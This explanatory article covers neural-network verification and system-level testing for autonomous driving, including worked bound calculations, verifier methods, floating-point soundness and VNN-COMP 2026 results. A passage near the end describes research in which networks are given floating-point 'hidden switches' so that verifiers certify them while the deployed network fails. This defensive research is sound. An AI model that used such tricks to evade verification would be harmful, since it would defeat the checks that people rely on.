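# Neural-network verification and system-level testing of autonomous driving

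## What is being checked when a network is verified and when a vehicle is tested?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes an autonomous vehicle, and much of that software now consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose numerical parameters developers set by training on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Engineers check such a vehicle in two ways. Neural-network verification works at the component level, on one network by itself. A program called a verifier tries to prove a statement about the network for every input in a defined set. For example, it might prove that any change to the pixels of one camera image within a small limit moves the steering output by no more than two degrees. System-level testing examines the whole vehicle as it drives. Engineers put the vehicle, or a simulation of it, on a road with other traffic and record whether it keeps its lane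 and avoids collisions.

Network verification and vehicle testing grew out of different problems. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image classifiers that performed well could be made to give a wrong answer on every image they tried, by a change almost too small to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and one of the networks they fooled was a car detector. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Good accuracy on test images evidently did not guarantee correct answers on nearly identical images, so researchers began to look for proofs. Vehicle testers faced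 a space of possible driving scenarios that Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, call "effectively unbounded". No fleet can drive through all of it, and some of it is too dangerous to drive on purpose, so testers rely heavily on simulators. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global UN rules for fully automated driving, which call for manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

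### One camera frame through the driving stack

The driving stack is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. In the classical design it is a chain of modules, which are easiest to understand by following one image through them. Suppose the front camera of a car in town records a cyclist some way ahead, riding towards a parked van.

The perception module first marks the cyclist, the van and the free road surface in the image, and estimates where each object is. Tracking then links this cyclist to the one in earlier frames, so that later modules receive a single object with a speed and a direction instead of a new detection thirty times a second. Meanwhile, a localisation module combines sensor readings with a map to work out where the car is. Prediction forecasts the next few seconds, for example that the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the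 van. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car, perhaps one that slows it down to let the cyclist go first. Finally, control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can read what passes between the modules (a list of objects, a set of forecast paths, a planned trajectory) and can repair or replace one module without changing the rest. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may tune a perception module to a detection score that is only weakly related to how well the car plans. A detector's score can therefore improve without the car driving any better. When a network from a modular stack is verified, it is usually only one module of the stack, and its output may be a label or a box on an image rather than a movement of the car.

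An end-to-end network replaces some or all of these steps with a single trained function. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known early example, built at NVIDIA and later known as PilotNet. It had about 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards. It computed a steering command from each image of a single front camera, at 30 frames per second, with no separate lane detector or path planner. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding turns and lane changes. Bojarski and colleagues also noted that they could not cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers. Unlike a modular system, the network has no intermediate list of objects about which a verifier could prove properties, but its output is a driving command, which is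 closer to what people care about.

PilotNet replaced only the steps that lead to steering. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, used one network for everything from camera input to actuation. Many current designs lie between a chain of modules and a single opaque function, and Guan and colleagues rightly complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. UniAD, a research system from 2023, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but its developers trained them together to serve the final plan. Joint training makes such a system end-to-end, even though it may keep the intermediate steps. Even a network that replaces the entire stack is still a component, because the tyres, the road surface and the other drivers are outside it.

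### Open loop and closed loop

Consider a network whose only job is to take an image from a front camera and output a steering angle that should keep the car in its lane.

One way to check it is to play back a drive that a human made and compare the network's angle for each image with the angle the human chose. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, use, among other measures, the mean absolute error over *n* images,

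MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|,

where θᵢ is the recorded angle and θ̂ᵢ the network's. If the network steers too far left at image 100, image 101 is exactly what it would have been anyway, because the human was driving. This is the open loop: the outputs have no effect on later inputs.

In the closed loop, the network's steering commands affect the images it receives later. If the network orders a turn, the camera turns with the car, and after the short time the vehicle needs to carry out the command, the next image shows the road from a new direction. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator that reproduces this effect with recorded video. It passes the first frame to the network, feeds the resulting steering command into a mathematical model of the car's motion, and computes the car's new position and heading. It then warps the next recorded frame to show the view from there, passes that frame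 to the network, and repeats the process. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention by a human driver and moved the car back to the centre.

The loop matters because a small error in heading can become a lane departure if the network does not correct it. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. Without correction, it takes a little over four seconds to drift 1.5 metres off centre, the distance at which Ul Haq and colleagues count a lane departure. The network processes about 130 images in that time and can correct the steering after each one. Whether it does so depends on its output for images taken from a car that is off centre and slightly askew. Recordings of careful human driving contain very few such images,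 so Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images to the training data, each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper place within two seconds. Otherwise, they wrote, the car would slowly drift off the road.

The two kinds of check also measure different things. The open-loop result is an error in an angle, while the closed-loop result is a distance from the centre of a lane, and calculating the second from the first requires a model of how the car moves. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, make the same distinction in the literature on proofs. Some work proves properties of the learned component, usually stated as limits on its outputs, while other work includes the physical dynamics and proves properties of the controlled vehicle, such as its position and speed. Many safety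 requirements make sense only in the second form. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a rule that the car must not hit pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as well as the car.

"Component level" and "open loop" often go together, but they mean different things. A developer can run a complete driving stack over recorded sensor data, and the test is still open-loop. A researcher can also study a single network in closed loop by connecting it to a few equations of motion, with most of the vehicle left out.

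### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" has two meanings in this field, and they overlap in an awkward way.

In work on verification, "offline" means before deployment. Runtime verification instead monitors the vehicle while it drives, which *Automata based validation techniques* describes as checking a current execution against the specification. A runtime monitor covers only the drive in progress. For example, it might compare each planned path with a rule about following distance and trigger braking when the path breaks the rule.

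In work on testing, "offline" means that the network does not drive. Ul Haq and colleagues define offline testing as running the network as a separate unit on data produced without it, and online testing as embedding it in a real or simulated environment that responds to its outputs. By this definition, a simulated drive on a company's servers a year before the car goes on sale is online testing, even though it is offline in the sense used for verification. The safest way to tell which sense is meant is to check whether the phrase is "offline verification" or "offline testing".

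| Activity | When it happens | Does the network drive? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline verification | Before deployment | No, a program analyses the network | A proof, an input that breaks the property, or no answer |
| Offline testing | Usually before deployment | No, it runs on recorded or pre-generated images | Prediction errors |
| Online testing | Usually before deployment, mostly in a simulator | Yes | Safety violations, or none in the scenarios tried |
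| Runtime monitoring | During driving | Yes | An alarm or a fallback action when a check fails |

### The inputs nobody tried

If each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3 to the power of 10,000 possible images, a number with 4,772 digits. A person could not tell most of these images apart, and no test programme could test them all. Testing, falsification and proof differ most in what we can conclude from them about the images that were not tested.

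A passed test shows that the network gave an acceptable output for one input. Any broader conclusion depends on an assumption about how the test inputs were chosen. If they are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, the tester can use the results to estimate how often failures occur, though rare failures may still be missed. If the tester chose the inputs because they were easy to collect, even that estimate is doubtful.

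Falsification is a guided search for a failure. In Corso and colleagues' formulation, the search varies disturbances in the environment, such as a pedestrian's path or sensor noise, to find a drive that violates the safety requirement. The search is guided by a cost function. If the requirement is to avoid collisions, the cost can be the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the search keeps adjusting scenarios that came close to a collision. A failure found this way is conclusive because anyone can replay the scenario and watch it happen. If the search finds no failure, more searching justifies more confidence, but proving by sampling alone that none exists could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs.

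A network can pass every random test and still fail on nearby inputs that a guided search would find. In the original work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered the images, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, but changes found by optimisation, with an average size of only 0.058, caused an error on every image.

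A proof covers the untried inputs too, provided they belong to the stated set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to be proved as

**x** ∈ 𝒳 ⇒ **f**(**x**) ∈ 𝒴,

where **f** is the network, 𝒳 a set of inputs and 𝒴 the set of acceptable outputs. For the lane-keeping network, 𝒳 could be every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of one recorded image, and 𝒴 the steering angles within two degrees of the original output. This property is called local robustness. A verifier that succeeds has produced a certificate, in the technical sense of a proof for that set; the word has nothing to do with approval by a regulator. The certificate holds for every image in 𝒳 without exception. For an image in which one pixel differs by slightly more than ε, it guarantees nothing.

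How far one can trust a certificate depends on the verifier. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete one settles every query, given enough time: it never answers "unknown", and when it reports a violation, the violation is real. Completeness is expensive. Computer scientists have shown that deciding even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. In the notation of *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the computed set f̂(X) contains the true one, f(X), which researchers call the reachable set. (For a moving vehicle, the reachable set consists of the states it can get into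 from given starting states within a given time.)

Suppose the permitted steering range is −2 to +2 degrees, and the network's true outputs over the input set run from −1.1 to +1.3. A verifier that computes the range −1.6 to +1.8 has proved the property, because the true range must lie inside the computed one. A less precise verifier might compute −2.4 to +2.5. This doesn't prove the property, even though it holds, because the network may never produce the outputs beyond two degrees. The verifier should return "unknown", though Liu and colleagues note that some programs report a violation in this situation. A tester who samples a thousand inputs might find outputs from −0.9 to +1.0. This range lies inside the true one, so it can't prove that all outputs stay within the limits. Soundness matters most for safety because an unsound verifier can certify a network that fails, whereas an incomplete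 one takes up the user's time and misses some proofs.

### The conditions a vehicle is meant for

Developers first define the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, and they try to show that it can drive in those conditions rather than anywhere. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the standard SAE J3016, whose wording BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats. An ODD can also limit geography and time of day, and can require certain road features to be present or absent. A vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

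According to guidance from the University of York, developers who have defined a vehicle's operating conditions should demonstrate that it drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined domain, they may have to narrow it.

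An ODD makes testing more manageable, since a freeway system needs no trials at roundabouts, but even a narrow domain contains an unlimited number of different situations. An ODD is also hard to translate into the input set of a proof. Developers describe an ODD in terms of rain, speed and road type, while the set 𝒳 for a camera network is usually a range of pixel values around a particular image. No known range of pixel values corresponds to "fair weather". Verifying the lane-keeping network around a thousand recorded images gives proofs for a thousand small regions of image space, but the car will encounter images from everywhere in its domain.

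## How does a verifier prove that a network's output stays within limits?

A verifier computes with the whole input set at once instead of trying images one by one. It starts from the range of values that each pixel may take, works out limits for the values inside the network, and ends with limits on the output. Methods differ mainly in how much they overestimate the range of outputs and how long they take.

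### Local robustness as a formula

Let **x** be the recorded image, written as a list of pixel values, and **x′** any other image of the same size. Verification papers usually measure the distance between them with the maximum norm,

‖**x′** − **x**‖∞ = the largest value of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all pixels *i*.

The images within distance ε of **x** are called a "ball" in this norm, although they form a box, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, ε = 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two shades. Slightly brightening the whole picture keeps it inside this ball, but a fly on the lens that blackens only twenty pixels moves it far outside.

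A classifier computes a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at **x** with radius ε if

label(**x′**) = label(**x**) for every **x′** with ‖**x′** − **x**‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is the definition that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used in *Reluplex*, one of the first programs to verify networks of a useful size. For a steering network, the definition uses a tolerance δ, such as the two degrees in the lane-keeping example:

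|f(**x′**) − f(**x**)| ≤ δ for every **x′** with ‖**x′** − **x**‖∞ ≤ ε.

Katz and colleagues applied a similar output tolerance to global robustness, a stronger property that covers every pair of nearby inputs instead of the neighbours of one image. The proof needs two copies of the network side by side, and they completed it only for small networks.

People have to choose ε and δ without guidance from the definition. The definition also doesn't require the original output to be right, so a network that steers towards the verge for **x** and all its neighbours still counts as robust at **x**.

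Both definitions require certain numbers to stay positive. For a classifier, these are the original label's score minus the score of each other class. For a steering network, they are the distances from the output to the two ends of the permitted range. Verifiers usually add the subtractions to the network as a last layer, then look for the minimum of each number over a box of inputs.

### A network with two inputs

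Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear function, and its minimum over a box would be easy to compute. The ReLU makes this hard because it bends at zero.

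The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0.5 and 1.5.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ represent the brightness of two pixels, in arbitrary units, and the output y is a steering angle in degrees. The recorded input is (1, 1), for which y = ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2. The permitted inputs form the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around it, so each pixel can range from 0.5 to 1.5. The task is to prove two true statements about every permitted input, first that y > 0.4 and then that y > 0.8.

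### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to get the upper limit.

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
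- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 1 and 3.
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1.
- y lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3.

The result, y ≥ 0, is correct but proves neither property. For y to equal 0, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) would both have to be 1. The first equals 1 only at the input (0.5, 0.5) and the second only at (1.5, 0.5), so no single input gives y = 0. The calculation combines these extremes anyway because an interval doesn't show which inputs produced its ends. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. In a deep network the overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer, and the final range may be too wide to be useful. But interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network.

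### Straight lines around a bent function

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It keeps the connection to the inputs by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a cheaper calculation has already shown that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. There are three cases:

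- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and ReLU(z) = z exactly.
- If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and ReLU(z) = 0 exactly.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable" and needs two lines. The upper one joins the ends of the graph, so that ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower one passes through zero, so that ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never below 1, so its ReLU is always active. The other ReLU is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, and its upper line is

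ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

Since y subtracts this ReLU, a lower limit on y requires an upper limit on the ReLU:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.5:

y ≥ 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This proves y > 0.4 but not y > 0.8. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the ReLU outputs 0 but the upper line gives 0.5, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between the computed limit and the true minimum of 1.

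The last step needs no search, even for a million pixels, because the minimum of a linear expression over a maximum-norm ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here that is 1.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards layer by layer, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until the inequality contains only pixels. Lines can enclose smooth activation functions such as tanh in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues showed that the running time for a ReLU network with *m* layers of *n* neurons grows polynomially, as m²n³.

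The lower line leaves a choice of slope. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. That isn't always best for the final output. Take a slightly different network, w = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the same box. Its true minimum is 0.5. The ReLU now has a plus sign, so the lower line applies:

w ≥ x₁ + α(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂.

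The minimum over the box is 0.5(1 + α) − 1.5α = 0.5 − α. The area rule sets α = 1 and gives −0.5, while α = 0 gives the exact answer, 0.5. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore treated every α as adjustable and improved the bounds by gradient steps, much as developers train a network, a method known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the optimisation at any point.

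### Branch and bound

CROWN's lower bound is below the exact minimum of y only because one ReLU is unstable. A verifier can make that ReLU stable in each half by splitting the box according to the sign of x₁ − x₂.

If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the ReLU is active:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ ≥ 2 × 0.5 = 1.

If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the ReLU is inactive:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 0 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

So y ≥ 1 everywhere. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives exactly 1, which means the bound can't be improved.

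| Method | Lower limit on y | Proves y > 0.4? | Proves y > 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 | No | No |
| CROWN | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 1 (exact) | Yes | Yes |

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits on one unstable neuron, computes a bound for each part, sets aside the parts it has proved, and splits the others again. It stops when no parts remain or when it finds an input for which the network violates the property. The smallest bound among the parts always holds for the whole box, so an interrupted run still gives a valid lower bound. With *k* unstable neurons there could be 2ᵏ parts, but in practice good bounds prove many of them early, without further splitting. Much of the skill in building a verifier is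 in choosing which neuron to split.

Splitting creates a complication that the example happens to hide. In the first half of the box, the bound 2x₂ ≥ 1 holds whether or not x₁ ≥ x₂, so the calculation could ignore that condition. For w it can't. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, w equals 2x₁ − x₂, and the minimum of that expression over the whole box is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, at the input (0.5, 1.5). But this input belongs to the other half. Plain CROWN has no way to use the condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *Beta-CROWN*. They subtract a multiple of the non-negative quantity, β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0. Within this half the subtraction can only lower the expression, so any lower limit on the new expression also holds for the old one. With β = 1,

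2x₁ − x₂ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ ≥ 0.5,

which is exact. The program finds good values of β by gradient steps, as it does for α.

The conditions also matter for completeness. Suppose a network has another neuron with input x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. One combination of splits then requires x₁ − x₂ to be negative and also at least 0.5. No input meets both conditions, but a method that ignores them may still compute a negative bound for this empty part, and it then has no unstable neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that some earlier work had assumed completeness, and they used a slower linear-programming solver to detect such parts. In β-CROWN, adjusting the multipliers can raise an empty part's bound without limit, which shows that the part is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN, combined with branch and bound, is sound and complete for ReLU networks. On 100 properties of a small image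 classifier, with a one-hour limit for each, an older branch-and-bound program based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3, partly because it can use graphics processors.

### Handing the problem to a general solver

A different approach is to write the question as a set of constraints and give it to an existing solver. The constraints describe the network, the input box and a *violation* of the property, for example y ≤ 0.8. Any values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", no such values exist and the property is proved.

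Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, is a family of methods for checking whether logical combinations of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. SMT expresses r = ReLU(b) as "either b ≥ 0 and r = b, or b < 0 and r = 0". A solver that tries the alternatives one after another may have to examine 2ⁿ cases for *n* ReLUs.

Reluplex delays the choice as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing values of b and r that violate the ReLU. With y ≤ 0.8 in the example, where b = x₁ − x₂, the search might begin at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. There x₁ + x₂ = 1, so r would have to be 0.2, but b is 0. Moving x₁ to 0.7 repairs this by raising b to 0.2, but then x₁ + x₂ is 1.2, y is back at 1, and r would have to be 0.4. After a few such repairs to the same neuron, the program stops repairing it and splits on it instead. Both halves contradict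 y ≤ 0.8, which proves the property. In larger networks the repairs often succeed, and many neurons never need a split. Katz and colleagues tried eight simple queries on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while none of four general-purpose SMT solvers solved more than two within four hours.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable *t* that must be 0 or 1. For the unstable neuron in the example, the constraints are

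x₁ − x₂ = r − s, 0 ≤ r ≤ 1 − t, 0 ≤ s ≤ t.

With t = 0, s must be zero and r = x₁ − x₂, so the neuron is active. With t = 1, r must be zero and the neuron is inactive. Minimising x₁ + x₂ − r under these constraints gives 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) give the general form in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. It contains constants that must be at least as large as the neuron's input can get in either direction, so a less computationally demanding method has to find limits on that input first. Here, the interval calculation gives 1 for both constants.

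If *t* can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow any r and s with r + s ≤ 1. Substituting s = r − (x₁ − x₂) gives r ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), which is CROWN's upper line. The linear method thus solves the exact encoding without requiring *t* to be a whole number. Mixed-integer solvers restore that requirement by branching on *t*, and a neural-network verifier does the same when it splits on the sign of a neuron's input.

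### Why exact answers can take so long

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, by turning a classic logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to make every clause true at once by a suitable choice of true or false for each variable. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

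1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The clause fails only for p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, when the expression becomes 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. In every other case p + q + (1 − r) is at least 1, and the ReLU returns zero. A network can compute one such expression for each of *n* clauses and add them up. Its output reaches *n* only if some choice satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below *n* could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for all formulas.

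The published proof contained mistakes. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each one to be close to 0 or 1. The original construction required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½ would work, because the left side is the distance of x from ½. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

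The repaired proof that the problem is in NP shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Once each ReLU is specified as active or inactive, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time too. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained network need not resemble an encoded logic puzzle. It explains why exact verifiers need time limits, but not how long any particular network will take to verify.

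### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A third property of the example network, y > 1.2, is false because the input (0.5, 0.5) gives y = 1. A verifier that tries this input can report it as a counterexample. CROWN alone returns "unknown", because its lower limit of 0.5 is below 1.2. It also returns "unknown" for y > 0.8, which is true, because 0.5 is below 0.8 as well. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence of danger by itself, and neither is a timeout.

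Practical tools therefore combine a search for counterexamples with a search for proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the annual verifier competition, first runs a gradient-based attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, SuperSimple tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. Stronger tools go on to use branch and bound.

Wang and colleagues give evidence of how often a verifier returns "unknown" when the property is true. They tested 1,000 images at a fixed radius on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. CROWN proved local robustness for 16.0% of the images, and β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 69.9%. More than half of the images were therefore robust, but CROWN could not prove it. An attack found no counterexample for 84.2% of the images, so about 14% had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

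If the verifier returns "unknown", the developer can allow more time, use a tighter method, retrain the network or try to prove the property for a smaller radius. At one test input in the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and a proof at 0.025. If none of these options works, the property remains unproved, and a safety argument can't rely on it.

The competition's scoring reflects the importance of soundness. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

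### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All the arithmetic so far used real numbers, as most verification theory does. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example in *No Soundness in the Real World*: the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding removes the 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, depending on the software and on how many images they process together. The network in the vehicle therefore differs slightly from the function that the verifier analysed.

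Szász and colleagues used the discrepancy to build an attack. They built neurons that compute sums of this kind and used the result as a hidden switch inside a digit classifier. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another worked normally on images in batches of ten but failed on images processed one at a time, on the same graphics processor and software. The team tested ten verifier configurations, and each missed at least two of the hidden switches. Several of these tools account for their own rounding errors, but only to correctly bound the network as computed with exact real numbers, and the deployed network's outputs can differ because its arithmetic is rounded.

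Floating-point rounding can make a certificate false, but at the usual radii this probably matters very little for a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code had been formally verified. For three normally trained image classifiers, the false certificates he found were at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii found none. He then added a huge constant inside the digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This change has almost no effect in real arithmetic, but in floating point it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and 9,549 of 10,000 test images were certified. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby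 image that the network labelled differently.

The danger is greatest when a company verifies a network that it did not train. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and a supplier who manipulates the network so that the verifier does not detect its weakness.

One remedy is to add a bound on the rounding error to the certificate, as Murray does. This loses few proofs on most of his networks, but so far it covers only simple, fully connected ones. Another is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. The results in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) suggest that general tools for this are not ready. On 912 tasks, ESBMC in its basic configuration made no mistakes but settled only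 162, while CBMC settled 371 correctly and got 121 wrong.

Counterexamples have the same problem in reverse, and the organisers of the 2026 competition revised their rules because of it. In the example, the property y > 0.99995 is true because the minimum of y is 1. A tool might still submit the input (0.5, 0.5) as a counterexample, although y exceeds the limit there by only 0.00005. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a fixed tolerance, to allow for rounding. If the tolerance was large enough, one tool could prove the property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

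Under the new rules, the submitted input must lie exactly in the permitted set. The organisers run the network on it using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Fixing the software and processor makes the verdict reproducible, but the reference run is itself a floating-point calculation, so a borderline case might come out differently on another version or machine.

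A certificate needs to apply to the network as it runs on the car's own computer. A certificate for a 32-bit network on a workstation doesn't automatically carry over to a vehicle that uses a different number format or adds in a different order. Deploying a quantised network, which computes with whole numbers, can reduce this mismatch. As long as the totals stay within range, whole-number sums are the same in any order, and a verifier can analyse exactly the arithmetic that the vehicle will perform.

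## Which driving networks and disturbances can be verified today?

Verifiers can now prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For driving-related networks, however, most proofs either cover images only about 50 pixels wide or allow only disturbances far smaller than those a moving car produces. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition.

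### The 2026 competition

Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. They scale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had six more with 245. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, up from seven in the report on the previous edition by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound, won both times. These are the 2026 results of the top five tools and of SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal entry,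 on the regular track:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the sophisticated methods matter mostly for proofs. Two people at Stony Brook University built the new Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

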